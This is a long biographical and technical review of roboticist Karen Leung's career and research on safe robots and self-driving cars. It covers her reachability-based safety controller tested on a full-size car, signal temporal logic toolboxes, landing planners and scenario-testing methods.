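# Karen Leung: career and research on safe robots and self-driving cars

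## Education, posts, collaborators and honors

Karen Leung is a roboticist and assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle, where she runs the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Laboratory. She researches how robots and self-driving cars can move among people without hurting them. In *Karen explores how humans and robots can safely and effectively interact*, an interview with the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, Leung said she also wants to "make humans feel safe around robots". This is a separate requirement because a robot that always stops in time can still frighten the person in front of it.

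Such machines increasingly rely on deep learning, with engineers training parts of the software on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. In her doctoral dissertation, *On using formal methods for safe and robust robot autonomy* (2021), Leung argued that the more of a robot's software is trained, the harder it is to establish how safely the robot will perform and to explain what it does. People near a robot are also hard to predict. A driver merging onto a busy highway has to guess whether an approaching car will speed up or yield, which depends partly on what the merging driver does first.

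Engineers call the layers of software that run a robot its autonomy stack. Perception turns camera and laser readings into objects with positions, and prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning then chooses a path for the next few seconds, and low-level control turns that path into steering, braking and throttle commands. An error in one layer affects the layers after it. For example, if perception misses a cyclist, the planner cannot steer around them.

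Leung's dissertation uses two formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and for checking or enforcing it. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability finds every state from which a robot is no longer guaranteed to be able to avoid a collision. Leung and her colleagues used it in a safety controller that they tested on a full-size car. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always stay two meters away". Leung put such rules into a form that can be used in machine learning.

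### From Sydney to Seattle

Leung took a combined degree at the University of Sydney, which her department's profile, the University of Washington's *Karen Leung*, lists as a B.S. in Mathematics (Advanced) and a B.Eng. in Aeronautical (Space) Engineering. She then earned a master's degree and a PhD in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University. Marco Pavone supervised the PhD, and J. Christian Gerdes and Mac Schwager sat on the committee. Pavone and Edward Schmerling have been her coauthors ever since. Schmerling was first author of a 2018 paper with Leung and Pavone on how a robot car can negotiate with a human driver at a highway ramp. Gerdes coauthored the work on the full-size car experiments. Leung recalled in Stanford Engineering's *Karen Leung* that she ran her algorithms on a racetrack through the university's Dynamic Design Lab.

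The logic half of Leung's Stanford dissertation began during an internship at the Toyota Research Institute. She worked there with Nikos Arechiga, and a workshop accepted their first joint paper on the subject in April 2020. A month later, a transportation conference accepted another paper she had written with Jonathan DeCastro of the same institute.

According to her news page at the University of Washington, Leung joined the chipmaker NVIDIA in March 2021 as an intern in the autonomous-driving research group that Pavone led. She defended her PhD that July and became a research scientist in the group in September. Also in July 2021, she released a preprint with Andrea Bajcsy, now at Carnegie Mellon University, in which they proposed HJ reachability as a common language for comparing rival definitions of safe driving.

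At NVIDIA, Leung worked with Sushant Veer, Yuxiao Chen and Sever Topan, among others. She and Topan studied which obstacles a car's perception layer must not miss. In a 2022 paper, they defined a zone around the car inside which an obstacle could matter. A 2023 refinement accounted for the car's planned maneuver and shrank the zones by up to 76%, according to the abstract on the research page of the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab. By then Leung had moved to UW, where she started in September 2022.

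### The laboratory and the posts beside it

The Control and Trustworthy Robotics Laboratory, or CTRL, opened the same month. According to the lab's *Official launch of CTRL*, it absorbed the Autonomous Flight Systems Lab, whose members work on guidance, navigation and control for autonomous vehicles and often run flight tests at Carnation Farm. Field projects have continued, and the lab's news list includes two from 2023, a drone system for wilderness search and rescue that flies beyond the operator's line of sight, and computer vision for salmon monitoring led by Tribes.

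The lab is small, with five doctoral students, one master's student and two undergraduates listed on the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab's *People* page. More than half of its two dozen past members were undergraduates. Some of the students have their own funding, including Chris Hayner, who won a NASA graduate fellowship in 2023, and Kazuki Mizuta, who became an Amazon Fellow in 2024. Leung's own funding has come from an endowed faculty fellowship, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Besides her CAREER Award, the NSF funds an eye-tracking project that should make autonomous systems more trustworthy, according to the department's magazine, University of Washington's *Highflight* (2025).

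Leung also holds an adjunct position in computer science at UW, and many of her lab's collaborations cross departments or universities. She works with Behçet Açıkmeşe, an aerospace engineer in her department, on landing and trajectory planning, and with Eunsuk Kang at Carnegie Mellon on temporal logic. Natasha Jaques, in UW computer science, co-wrote a June 2026 preprint with her about extracting generally useful behavior from demonstrators with different goals.

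Leung remains a part-time faculty scientist in NVIDIA's Autonomous Vehicle Research Group, according to her homepage, *Karen Leung*. Since July 1, 2025, she has also directed the UW+Amazon Science Hub, a partnership that began in February 2022 with an initial $1.9 million from Amazon. She succeeded the founding director, Josh Smith. In the University of Washington's *Karen Leung appointed UW–Amazon Science Hub Director* (2025), the dean of engineering, Nancy Allbritton, described the job as developing research and education programs in robotics, artificial intelligence and machine learning, including doctoral fellowships and joint research projects. Leung said in the UW + Amazon Science Hub's announcement (2025) that she hoped to keep the seed funding and fellowships growing and to bring in researchers and Amazon business units from beyond robotics and AI. The program for the 2026 robotics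 showcase, on the Hub's events page, lists her as director.

### HALO: choosing where to land

The best example of the lab's aerospace work is HALO, a planner for landing on terrain that hasn't been surveyed closely. A vehicle descending over such terrain has to head for a site before it can detect the small rocks there, and by the time it detects them, it may lack the height or fuel to go elsewhere. *HALO*, by Hayner, Buckner and colleagues including Leung and Açıkmeşe (2023), combines a site finder with a descent planner that delays the final choice of site.

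The site finder takes a cloud of points from a laser scan of the ground and calculates which way the surface faces at each spot. A neural network then uses this to classify terrain as safe or unsafe. The network runs 30 times with some of its units switched off at random, and the software treats ground as unsafe if the results vary too much, regardless of their average. It then fits the largest circles it can into the safe areas and checks each at higher resolution, ruling out any surface that tilts more than 8 degrees.

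The descent planner looks for the path that needs the least total thrust, within limits on thrust, tilt and speed. It plans for several landing sites at once and keeps the paths together as long as possible before they branch. Delaying the branch makes the paths somewhat less efficient, so the planner limits how much worse each may be than the best direct path (10% in the simulations). An earlier method, deferred-decision trajectory optimization (DDTO), also planned this way, but only once and with a fixed set of sites. HALO's version replans when fewer than three usable sites remain, uses the site finder to bring the number back up to seven, and commits to a site for good below 65 meters.

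Hayner and colleagues landed a simulated quadrotor in four environments of increasing difficulty, on a Martian surface modeled from NASA imagery but with Earth's gravity and air. They compared the new planner with DDTO in a simpler test that did not use the site finder. The vehicle started at 150 meters, the landing sites were placed at random, and each site had a 1% chance of failing at every time step. DDTO landed successfully 72.41% of the time and the new planner 85.56%, with almost identical total thrust. The lab's reported 18.16% increase is relative; the difference is about 13 percentage points. The paper reports 100 trials, but 100 yes-or-no outcomes cannot produce a rate of 72.41%, so the rates must be based on some other count. The test is decent evidence for replanning, but it doesn't measure how often the site finder would misjudge real ground.

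### Finding and inventing hard cases with NVIDIA

Two recent papers with the NVIDIA group concern testing. Most recorded driving involves little interaction between road users, so a car can score well on it without having to respond to anyone. In nuScenes, a widely used public set of driving recordings, fewer than 10% of scenes involve significant interaction. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to identify interactive scenes automatically.

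They ask how much everyone else's behavior would change if one vehicle had behaved differently. Two cars side by side on a divided road may be close without affecting each other at all, so distance is a poor guide. The general form of the measure is

S(ξ) = D( F(ξ), F(G(ξ)) )

where ξ is a traffic scene, G edits it, F predicts a probability distribution over the future paths of the road users, and D measures how far apart two such distributions lie. Ding and colleagues tried many choices for each part. The best results came from replacing a vehicle's recent past with short stock maneuvers from the data, such as a left turn or a lane change, and from using the Wasserstein distance for D. This distance is the least total "work" needed to reshape one distribution into the other, so it registers how far the predicted paths have moved.

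To see whether the scores matched human judgment, the team had five annotators each compare 1,000 pairs of scenes and choose the more interactive one. They trained a reward model on those choices and used it to rank the whole validation set. The surprise ranking correlated with the reward model's ranking at more than 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rankings based on simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest car or the number of cars nearby, correlated at less than 0.3. The reward model and the surprise score both rely on a motion predictor, so some of the agreement may come from that similarity and not from human opinion. In a separate check that avoids this problem, the team sorted the scenes into five groups by surprise score. The average time to collision fell as the score rose, both for a planner that held its lane and speed and for a learned planner.

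Training a planner somewhat more often on the high-scoring scenes also improved its results on accuracy and safety measures, but a planner trained on little else overfitted to a few difficult cases and got worse. Ding and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to the prediction model, whose output can change sharply after a small change in its input.

Surprise potential can only find recorded scenes, while StressDream, from June 2026, generates new ones. It works with video world models, which are learned simulators that take a robot's camera footage and intended actions and produce video of what might happen next. Developers use these models to test a robot's policy, the learned rule that picks its actions, without risking hardware. But each video shows only one possible future. If a robot arm drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, the beans may spill, but several sampled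 videos in a row may show a clean landing.

These world models generate each video from random noise, and for a given camera history and set of actions, the noise alone determines which future appears. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for noise that produces a bad outcome, which the user describes in words. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, judges whether the outcome occurs in the clip, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The method adjusts the noise step by step to raise this score. An unrestricted search would drift toward noise unlike any used in the world model's training, and the videos would become nonsensical, so the method also penalizes noise whose overall size, internal correlations or frequency content differ from those of ordinary random noise.

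On 100 robot-arm action sequences that had ended in failure, the steered videos showed the failure in 94% of cases, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling. Because every sequence had failed, this result doesn't measure how often the method would flag a safe action. The evidence on false alarms comes from other tests. In a toy driving problem with known dynamics, the method rarely flagged trajectories that could not fail. When the team steered the videos toward spills, beans came out of an open bag but not a closed one.

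Seo and colleagues then retrained a robot-arm policy on successful demonstrations, giving a tenth of the normal weight to any that failed in the steered videos. The success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials on each task. A world model without collisions in its training data could not produce them even under steering, which is a concern for driving. The team takes this as a sign that StressDream does not invent impossible events, which seems right, but it also means that a simulator trained only on uneventful driving will understate the risk of crashes. Speed is another obstacle, as current world models need several minutes to generate each video.

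### Honors

In 2018, Leung won the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship, which the chipmaker gives to doctoral students for research proposals. She received the William F. Ballhaus Prize for best PhD thesis at her graduation ceremony in June 2022.

Later that year she was one of six UW professors to receive the Science Hub's first faculty awards, three years before she became its director. The award offered up to $100,000 for a one-year project on warehouse robots. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon and University of Washington announce inaugural Science Hub faculty research awards*, the robots would move in ways that make their intentions easy to read, so that people cooperate with them early and emergency safety maneuvers become rarer. At UW Leung also holds the Juris Vagners and Linda Christianson Endowed Faculty Fellowship, which has supported her since the lab's launch.

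Leung won the 2024 Outstanding Undergraduate Research Mentor Award after her students nominated her. In 2025 the NSF gave her a CAREER Award, its grant for early-career faculty. Sprague (2025) reported for the department, in *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems*, that the five-year grant funds data-driven models of how people keep one another safe in crowded places.

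## A safety controller tested on a full-size car at Stanford

The first half of Leung's dissertation, *On using formal methods for safe and robust robot autonomy*, deals with traffic weaving, in which two cars traveling side by side near a highway ramp must swap lanes within a short stretch of road. At the outset, neither driver knows which car will go first. Leung and her colleagues built a planner that negotiates with the other driver, then put a safety controller beneath it in case the negotiation goes wrong.

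### Predicting the other driver

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues built the planner from recordings of people in a driving simulator (*Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, 2017). Nineteen pairs of drivers swapped lanes 1,105 times, without talking, on 135 meters of straight road at about 29 m/s (65 mph). In some trials, one car was slightly faster but started behind. When the faster car was in the left lane and needed one second to catch up, it went first 85.7% of the time. When it needed three seconds, it went first 66.7% of the time. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, the car in the left lane went first 38.2% of the time.

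A single best guess about the other driver is little use here. A later tutorial, *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of two pedestrians walking toward each other. They may pass on the left or on the right, but averaging the two outcomes would predict a collision.

The planner therefore uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that can learn several distinct outcomes and a probability for each. Its prediction has the form

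p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

where x is everything both cars have done so far plus a plan the robot is considering, and y is what the human driver does over the next 1.5 seconds. The variable z can take 25 values. One part of the network gives each value a probability, and another generates driver actions for a given value. Nobody labels the values, but in training some of them come to stand for recognizable behaviors, such as braking or speeding up. Ivanovic and colleagues report that only a few have significant probability at any one time.

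Because x includes the robot's own plan, the planner can compare how the driver would respond to different plans. It divides the next 1.5 seconds into five windows and chooses one of eight actions for each, combining one of four accelerations with one of two lanes. The robot has already committed to an action for the first window, so 8⁴ = 4,096 plans remain. The planner samples 16 human responses to each plan, keeps the 32 plans with the lowest average penalty, and samples another 1,024 responses to each of those. It penalizes near-collisions, hard acceleration and distance from the target lane, and gives distance from the lane more weight as the road runs out. The search simulates nearly 100,000 responses and takes about a quarter of a second on one graphics card.

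People then drove against the robot in the simulator. In one trial, the robot edged toward the lane divider and accelerated, and the human driver braked and went second. In another, the driver kept accelerating, so the robot braked and let them go first. The trials show that the planner can revise a plan partway through. Schmerling and colleagues present them as examples and give no success rate, because they considered good behavior in this task nearly impossible to quantify.

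### Why the planner needs a layer beneath it

Schmerling and colleagues wrote that their robot is "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data" and that it needed emergency collision avoidance. Ivanovic and colleagues added that a model trained on recordings can mistake correlation for causation. If the recorded drivers sped up mostly when the other car was already yielding, the robot might learn that speeding up makes others yield.

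In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, which a journal published in 2020, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) give three reasons why such a planner cannot assure safety alone. The planner weighs the risk of a collision against other goals, so it can accept a little more risk for a quicker lane change. Its model may miss dangerous moves that are rare in the data. It also updates only about three times a second, which is too slow to respond to a sudden swerve.

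They therefore added a safety layer that uses no probabilities and treats the other driver as an opponent who may be trying to crash.

### The worst-case game

HJ reachability starts from the relative state of the two cars, the numbers that determine how the situation between them can develop. Leung and colleagues used seven: the other car's lengthwise position, sideways position, relative heading and speed, and the robot car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. To identify which states are collisions, the team used a function g(x), the distance between the rectangles that enclose the two cars. It is positive when the rectangles are apart and negative when they overlap.

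Now imagine a game in which the robot tries to keep the cars apart and the human tries to bring them together. The value function V(x) is the smallest gap that will ever occur if the game starts in state x and both sides play perfectly:

V(x) = max over robot policies, min over human policies, of the smallest g(x(s)) at any later time s

If V(x) is 0.5, the robot can always keep the cars at least half a meter apart. If V(x) ≤ 0, a perfect opponent can force contact. These states form the unsafe set, also known as the backward reachable set.

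The name comes from how a computer finds it, which is by working backward from the collision. With no time left to play, V is simply g. With one more time step on the clock, it becomes

V_new(x) = min( g(x), max over u_R, min over u_H, of V_old(x′) )

where x′ is the state one step later if the robot takes action u_R and the human takes action u_H. The smallest gap occurs either now or later, and what happens later depends on both players. In continuous time, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

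The computer repeats the step for every point on a grid of states until the unsafe set stops growing. The set stops growing only if the other car cannot catch the robot's car from far away, so the team gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction. Against a faster car, the unsafe set might keep growing, in which case engineers could guarantee safety only for a limited time.

The resulting unsafe set matches common sense in many places. If the robot's car is faster, the area just behind the other car is unsafe, because the other driver might brake. If the other car is faster, the area in front of it is unsafe. When the cars are side by side, the set is pear-shaped, because a car can swing its front out of the way more quickly than its rear.

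Some other methods use a forward reachable set, which contains every place the other car could be within a given time, and plan a path for the robot that stays out of it. Within a few seconds a car could be almost anywhere on the road, so avoiding the set soon rules out nearly every path. This is too cautious because the calculation leaves out the robot's ability to react. Someone driving beside a truck does not pull over just because it might swerve three seconds from now, since they expect to be able to respond if it does. The backward set accounts for such responses, so it stays reasonably small even over a long horizon.

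### From the unsafe set to the steering command

Earlier controllers based on HJ reachability let the robot do as it liked until V was nearly zero, then switched to the action that raises V fastest. This tends to mean extreme steering or braking, and it disregards the plan. Leung and colleagues' main insight was that several actions are often safe enough at that point. They defined the set of safety-preserving controls as

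U(x) = { u_R : min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0 }

Here f is the rate at which the relative state changes and ∇V is the gradient of V, so their product is the rate at which V changes. An action belongs to the set if V does not fall even when the other driver responds in the worst possible way.

A hundred times a second, the tracking controller calculates steering and drive or brake forces for about the next two seconds, aiming to stay close to the planned path without abrupt changes, and carries out the first part of that sequence. The safety layer does nothing while V is above a buffer of 0.05 meters. Once V falls to the buffer, the controller must choose from the safety-preserving set for the next three time steps, or 30 milliseconds, but it still picks the controls that best follow the plan. The robot can therefore nudge toward the other car to signal its intentions, as human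 drivers do, provided it can still get away.

Two shortcuts weaken the guarantee somewhat. The controller replaces the set of safe controls with a linear approximation so that it can finish its calculation in time. It can also violate the safety constraint at a high penalty, because otherwise the problem might have no solution and the car would get no command.

### On the test track

The team computed V in advance and stored it as a table, so the controller only had to look up values while driving. Computing V on a grid of about ten million points took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. As far as the team knew, nobody had done this before for a relative system with seven states. The grid was still coarse, with neighboring points 2.5 meters apart lengthwise and about 0.8 meters apart sideways, and the controller interpolated between them.

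The test car, X1, is a research vehicle from Stanford's Dynamic Design Lab that weighs nearly two tonnes and has electronically controlled steering, throttle and brakes. The team slowed the maneuver from a highway speed of about 28 m/s to about 8 m/s. In the main experiments, the other car was virtual. A person steered it with a joystick, and X1's software received its exact position. The joystick drivers were deliberately careless and swerved blindly toward X1.

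Leung and colleagues compared their controller with one that only tracked the plan and one that switched to full evasion. They scored safety by how far V fell below zero and for how long, and efficiency by the g-forces on the car. The tracking-only controller had the lowest g-forces, but it did not react to the intruding car, and its safety scores varied widely between scenarios. The switching controller was the safest by this measure, but it often braked heavily and swerved sharply, and in one comparison it went far outside its lane. Their controller was almost as safe as the switching controller, with g-forces almost as low as those of the tracking-only controller. This is good evidence that full evasion is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence about actual safety, because any error in V also affects the safety score.

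In some faster trials, the car also swerved completely out of its lane under the combined controller. The team therefore added a wall at the roadside and compared two ways of avoiding it in simulation. When they treated the wall as a second reachability problem, the car braked almost to a stop and then turned its wheels as far as they would go. This method intervenes at the last possible moment because it assumes the car can and will take extreme action. Simple limits on the car's sideways position over the next two seconds worked much better, and the car steered smoothly back onto the road.

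Such limits were not enough to avoid the other car. When the team set them by assuming that the other driver would hold course and speed, the robot's car crashed in simulation as the driver curved into its lane. The combined controller, which used the simple limits for the wall, avoided both the car and the wall. But it was not guaranteed to do so, because the team computed V without the wall, so the escape route that V relies on could lead into the wall.

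Finally, the team replaced the virtual car with a real radio-controlled model at one-tenth scale. X1 had to track the model with its own laser scanners, so its estimates of the model's position and speed were imperfect. In the example the team shows, the model edged toward X1, which swerved gently away. The average speed was only 4 m/s, close to the model's limit in the crosswinds while carrying a mast that made it visible to the scanners.

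### Why safety was not guaranteed

If V had been correct, either controller that used it should have been able to keep it above zero, but it dipped below zero in all the experiments and simulations. In one case it fell from about 0.5, its value when the cars start side by side at 8 m/s, to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. Leung and colleagues interpreted −0.3 to mean that the cars would overlap by 30 centimeters if both sides played perfectly from then on. X1 still avoided the other car, presumably because the other driver was careless and did not play perfectly.

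They attribute the error mainly to the steering. In computing V, they assumed that X1 could jump to any steering angle at once, but its wheels take about two seconds to turn from one extreme to the other. (The earlier conference version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018), gave this time as about one second, but the limits listed in the journal version imply 1.8 seconds.) V was therefore too optimistic about X1, because it was based on swerves that the car could not make in time. The coarse grid may have added to the error. The model also let the other car change direction instantly, which made V too pessimistic about what that car could do.

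A buffer above 0.5 would make the controller react earlier, which might give the steering time to catch up. But V is only about 0.5 when the cars are side by side, before anyone has done anything dangerous, so a buffer that large would push X1 out of its lane from the start. The cars could then never swap lanes, even if both drivers were careful. Even with the buffer at 0.05, another car could make X1 swerve by driving slightly off-center in its own lane.

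A better fix is to add the steering angle and a similar variable for the other car to the relative state, but this gives it eight or nine dimensions. If each new variable has nine grid points and computing time is proportional to grid size, the 70-hour computation would take 26 days with eight dimensions and nearly eight months with nine.

In the abstract, Leung and colleagues describe the controller as keeping an escape maneuver available "regardless of whatever future actions the other car takes". In the discussion, they concede that neither controller was "capable of guaranteeing safety in the strictest sense". The abstract's claim is accurate in theory, where the car can do everything the model assumes it can. The experiments with the actual car support only the conclusion that the controller avoided collisions with careless drivers at low speed.

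Leung and colleagues also doubted that absolute safety is realistic on a crowded road. They suggested redefining V inside the unsafe set to measure how bad a collision would be, for example by its kinetic energy. If a crash became unavoidable, the controller would then choose a slow or glancing one.

### Reachability in more dimensions since 2025

Some recent work makes the grid method faster. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) present a solver for graphics cards that recomputes the unsafe set 112 times a second for a problem with three states and 61 times a second with four. A car with such a solver could adjust its safety boundary when the road gets slippery, whereas X1 depended on a fixed table. However, the four-state result uses a coarse grid, and recomputing the set on a finer one takes 0.22 seconds. Weekly and Bayen say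 the computation still grows exponentially with the number of states, so their solver does not solve X1's problem.

For systems with more dimensions, researchers often replace the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at sampled states. One influential method, DeepReach (2021), has worked on systems with up to ten dimensions, according to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026). That would be enough to include X1's steering angle, but a trained network only approximates the solution. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training penalizes errors in both directions equally, so the network can label unsafe states as safe.

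To address this, they train the network to err on the side of caution by a chosen margin. They prove that the true unsafe set then lies inside the learned one, even if the model of the vehicle is wrong by up to that margin. The proof requires the network to meet the margin at every state, which sampling can make likely but not certain. In tests on systems with up to 13 dimensions, their method missed the fewest unsafe states and had the fewest collisions of the methods compared. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) is stricter and formally bounds the network's training error over the whole domain. This bound gives one set that certainly contains the true reachable set and another that certainly lies inside it.

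X1's tire forces depend on steering in such a complicated way that the team had no simple formula for the robot's best action and had to search through possible commands. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) addresses such systems with a method that solves the game numerically while the network trains.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to traffic weaving, in which two cars meet on a road narrowed by a stranded vehicle. The problem has ten state variables, including both steering angles, and training took about an hour. From typical starting positions, the learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 simulated runs. The researchers also put a learned safety filter on a small radio-controlled car, which completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision.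 Without the filter, it crashed three times on the first lap.

The two-car result does not yet match the conditions of the X1 experiment. One policy drives both cars, so neither driver is an opponent, and the steering can turn through its full range in a fifth of a second, about ten times faster than X1's. The safety certificate is statistical and allows violations from up to 1% of the states it covers.

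## Putting logical rules into machine learning

The second half of Leung's dissertation deals with rules that a designer knows but a trained network may not learn. The safety controller on X1 enforced a single rule, that the cars must never touch. Many other rules involve order and timing, such as "wait at the line for three seconds before crossing". A neural network learns these rules only to the extent that its training data reflect them. If the recorded drivers sometimes tailgate, a network trained to imitate them will probably tailgate too.

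### Scoring a rule

An STL rule is built from comparisons between a quantity and a number, such as "the distance to the person is more than 2 m". "Always" requires a comparison to hold at every moment in a time window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. "A until B" requires B to hold at some moment and A to hold at every moment up to and including that one.

Each rule also has a robustness score, which is positive if a motion satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a simple comparison, the score is the margin by which the comparison holds or fails. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the lower of the two scores.

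As an illustration, suppose a robot is 5, 4, 2.5 and 3 m from a person at four successive moments, and 6, 4, 2 and 0.8 m from its goal. The scores are:

- always stay more than 2 m from the person: min(3, 2, 0.5, 1) = 0.5
- eventually come within 1 m of the goal: max(−5, −3, −1, 0.2) = 0.2
- both rules together: min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2

The robot obeys both rules, but it only just reaches the goal.

### Training toward a rule

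*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) presented STLCG, the toolbox that grew out of Leung's time at the Toyota Research Institute. STLCG writes the robustness score as a computation graph, a network of simple operations such as subtraction, minimum and maximum. Standard machine-learning software can work backward through the graph to find the gradient, which describes how the score would change if the robot's position at each moment changed slightly. A planner can then use the gradient to adjust the robot's path and raise the score.

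A neural network can learn from the same gradient. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, becomes

L = L₀ + γ · max(0, −ρ)

where L₀ is the usual prediction error, ρ is the robustness of the network's output and γ sets how much the rule matters. The extra term disappears once the output obeys the rule. As Leung and colleagues point out, this encourages the network to obey but does not guarantee it.

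An exact minimum makes a poor training signal because it depends on only one moment. In the example, the whole gradient for "always stay more than 2 m away" falls on the third moment, when the robot is 2.5 m from the person. The fourth moment, at 3 m, gets none. STLCG can therefore use a smooth approximation, such as

smooth min(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/β) · log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

With β = 1, the third moment gets 52% of the gradient and the fourth gets 32%. But the score drops from 0.5 to −0.15, so the robot appears to break a rule that it obeys. With β = 10, the score is almost exact, but 99% of the gradient goes back to the third moment. A common compromise is to raise β gradually during training.

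The error is more dangerous for "eventually", because this kind of smooth maximum is always too high. If the robot stopped 1.1 m from the goal, it would fail the second rule, yet its smoothed score with β = 1 would be about 0.28. After training with smoothed scores, it is therefore safer to check the result with exact ones.

In one of the paper's planning experiments, a simulated robot had to visit region A, then stay in region B, while avoiding region C and keeping below 4 m/s. The initial path crossed C and ended in A. After 500 gradient steps, the path satisfied every requirement. Leung and colleagues expressed the order as "(eventually in A) until (eventually always in B)". Under STL's definitions, however, both halves are true from the start of any path that visits A and finishes in B, so "until" has the same effect here as "and". The robot visits A first only because it has to finish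 in B. Experts can write a weaker rule than they intended, and training won't reveal the mistake.

Another experiment used a rule to make up for short recordings. The team trained a network to predict the next ten steps of a signal from the previous ten. They knew that the signal would later settle between 0.4 and 0.6, but the training data ended too early to show this. They therefore ran the network's predictions past the end of the data and penalized any that failed to settle in that range. After training, the network predicted the next ten steps well, and its longer predictions settled in the right range. Both experiments were small demonstrations on invented data, and the team reported no success rates.

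Researchers outside the team have used the toolbox. *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (2022) describes a controller that takes the rule as an input, so one network can follow many rules. STLCG computes the robustness scores during training. If the controller fails on an unfamiliar rule, the method retrains part of the network.

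More recently, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*. They trained simulated drones and robot arms on tasks that a beginner almost never completes, such as hitting a ping-pong ball to a target. Robots learn little from trial and error before their first success, but a robustness score measures how close each failure came. They note that even smoothed gradients tend to concentrate on a few critical steps and fade over long motions, so they train a group of policies that share improvements but are pushed to behave differently. Their method had the highest average success rate on five of six tasks, and policies for two tasks also worked on real robots.

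### Evaluating every moment at once

STLCG was slow on long signals because it processed them one step at a time, starting from the end. Each step needed the previous step's result, so a graphics card, which gets its speed from doing many calculations at once, hardly helped.

Leung worked on a faster version with her student Kazuki Mizuta and with Parv Kapoor and Eunsuk Kang of Carnegie Mellon. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique from transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The software copies the signal into a grid with one column for each starting moment. It then masks the entries before that moment or outside the rule's time window, and takes the minimum or maximum of every column at the same time.

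For the robot's distance from the person, the four columns contain the margins (3, 2, 0.5, 1), (2, 0.5, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1), with minimums of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The software must compute all four minimums because rules can be nested. To score "eventually always stay more than 2 m away", for example, it finds the minimum margin from each moment onward and then takes the largest of these.

The research page of the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab reports a speedup of more than 1,000-fold, but this figure comes from a special case. On a laptop, the team scored an "always" rule on a 20-step signal for 90,000 different time windows in one batch. The older approach processed 190 windows one by one, taking 27.6 milliseconds per window. The paper reports that the new method took 1.87 milliseconds in total and 20.78 microseconds per window, but these times cannot both be right, since 1.87 milliseconds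 divided by 90,000 is about 21 nanoseconds. The 1,000-fold figure matches the 20.78-microsecond time. Much of the gain comes from batching, which was difficult in the old design because its graph changed with the window.

A broader test used six rules and signals of up to 512 steps. On a graphics card, STLCG++ reduced computing time by about 95% in the JAX software library and 85% in the PyTorch library. However, the grid uses memory, especially for "until", which needs a three-dimensional grid. On an ordinary processor, "until" took about nine times as long in JAX as with the earlier method.

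Masking also allows a rule's time window to be adjusted by gradient descent, which STLCG could not do. If the edges of the mask are gradual, a small shift in the window changes the score slightly. Kapoor and colleagues used this in two of their three robotics examples:

- **Planning:** A simulated robot had to spend as long as possible in a target region on its way to a goal. The planner adjusted the path and the time window together and settled on steps 20 to 43 of a 51-step path.
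- **Learning a rule from data:** Given noisy 20-step signals, the method found the longest window in which they stayed above zero, and the answer matched the true window apart from the noise.
- **Guiding a diffusion model:** This type of model generates paths by gradually removing noise, and the team used robustness scores to steer it toward paths that obeyed a rule. Of the generated paths, 52.34% satisfied a rule written with "until" and 62.50% satisfied one written with "and". Without a figure for unguided paths, it is hard to tell how much the steering helped.

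### Rules about images

STL needs measured quantities, which a robot that relies on cameras may not have. To check "the gripper is holding the cup", engineers would normally have to build a detector for holding, and another for each new concept. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), which Leung and Kang coauthored, proposed Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) as an alternative.

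An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces from an image, and similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. An ETL rule compares the current camera image with example images by the distance between their embeddings. For example, a rule might require a rescue robot to "eventually see something close to these pictures of a victim, and never see anything close to these pictures of fire". The score for a match is ε − d, where d is the distance to the nearest example and ε is a threshold.

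In an early planning test, a simulated robot had to visit two rooms in order. It succeeded with straight-line distance between embeddings, but with two other distance measures it reached only the first room.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned ETL into a monitor that checks rules while a robot is running. They measured its accuracy mainly by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases the monitor detects).

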